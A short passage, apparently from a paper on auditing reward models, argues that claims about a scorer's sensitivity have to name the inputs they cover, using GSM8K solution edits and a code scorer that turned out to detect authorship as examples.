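To make a general claim, the developer also needs to state which inputs it covers. The developer could make the same kind of correction in 500 randomly chosen solutions to GSM8K problems, all from one language model, and report the average change in energy and how often it fell. An auditor could then repeat the test on a new sample from the same source. The result would not extend to essays, to another language model's solutions or to a retrained scorer. Length, for example, has opposite effects in older and newer reward models.

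A long list of tested edits can still miss the property that matters most. Manchingal and colleagues found that their programming scorer detected which language model wrote the code, but only because they thought to swap the code's style. Edits that only introduced or fixed bugs would not have revealed this.
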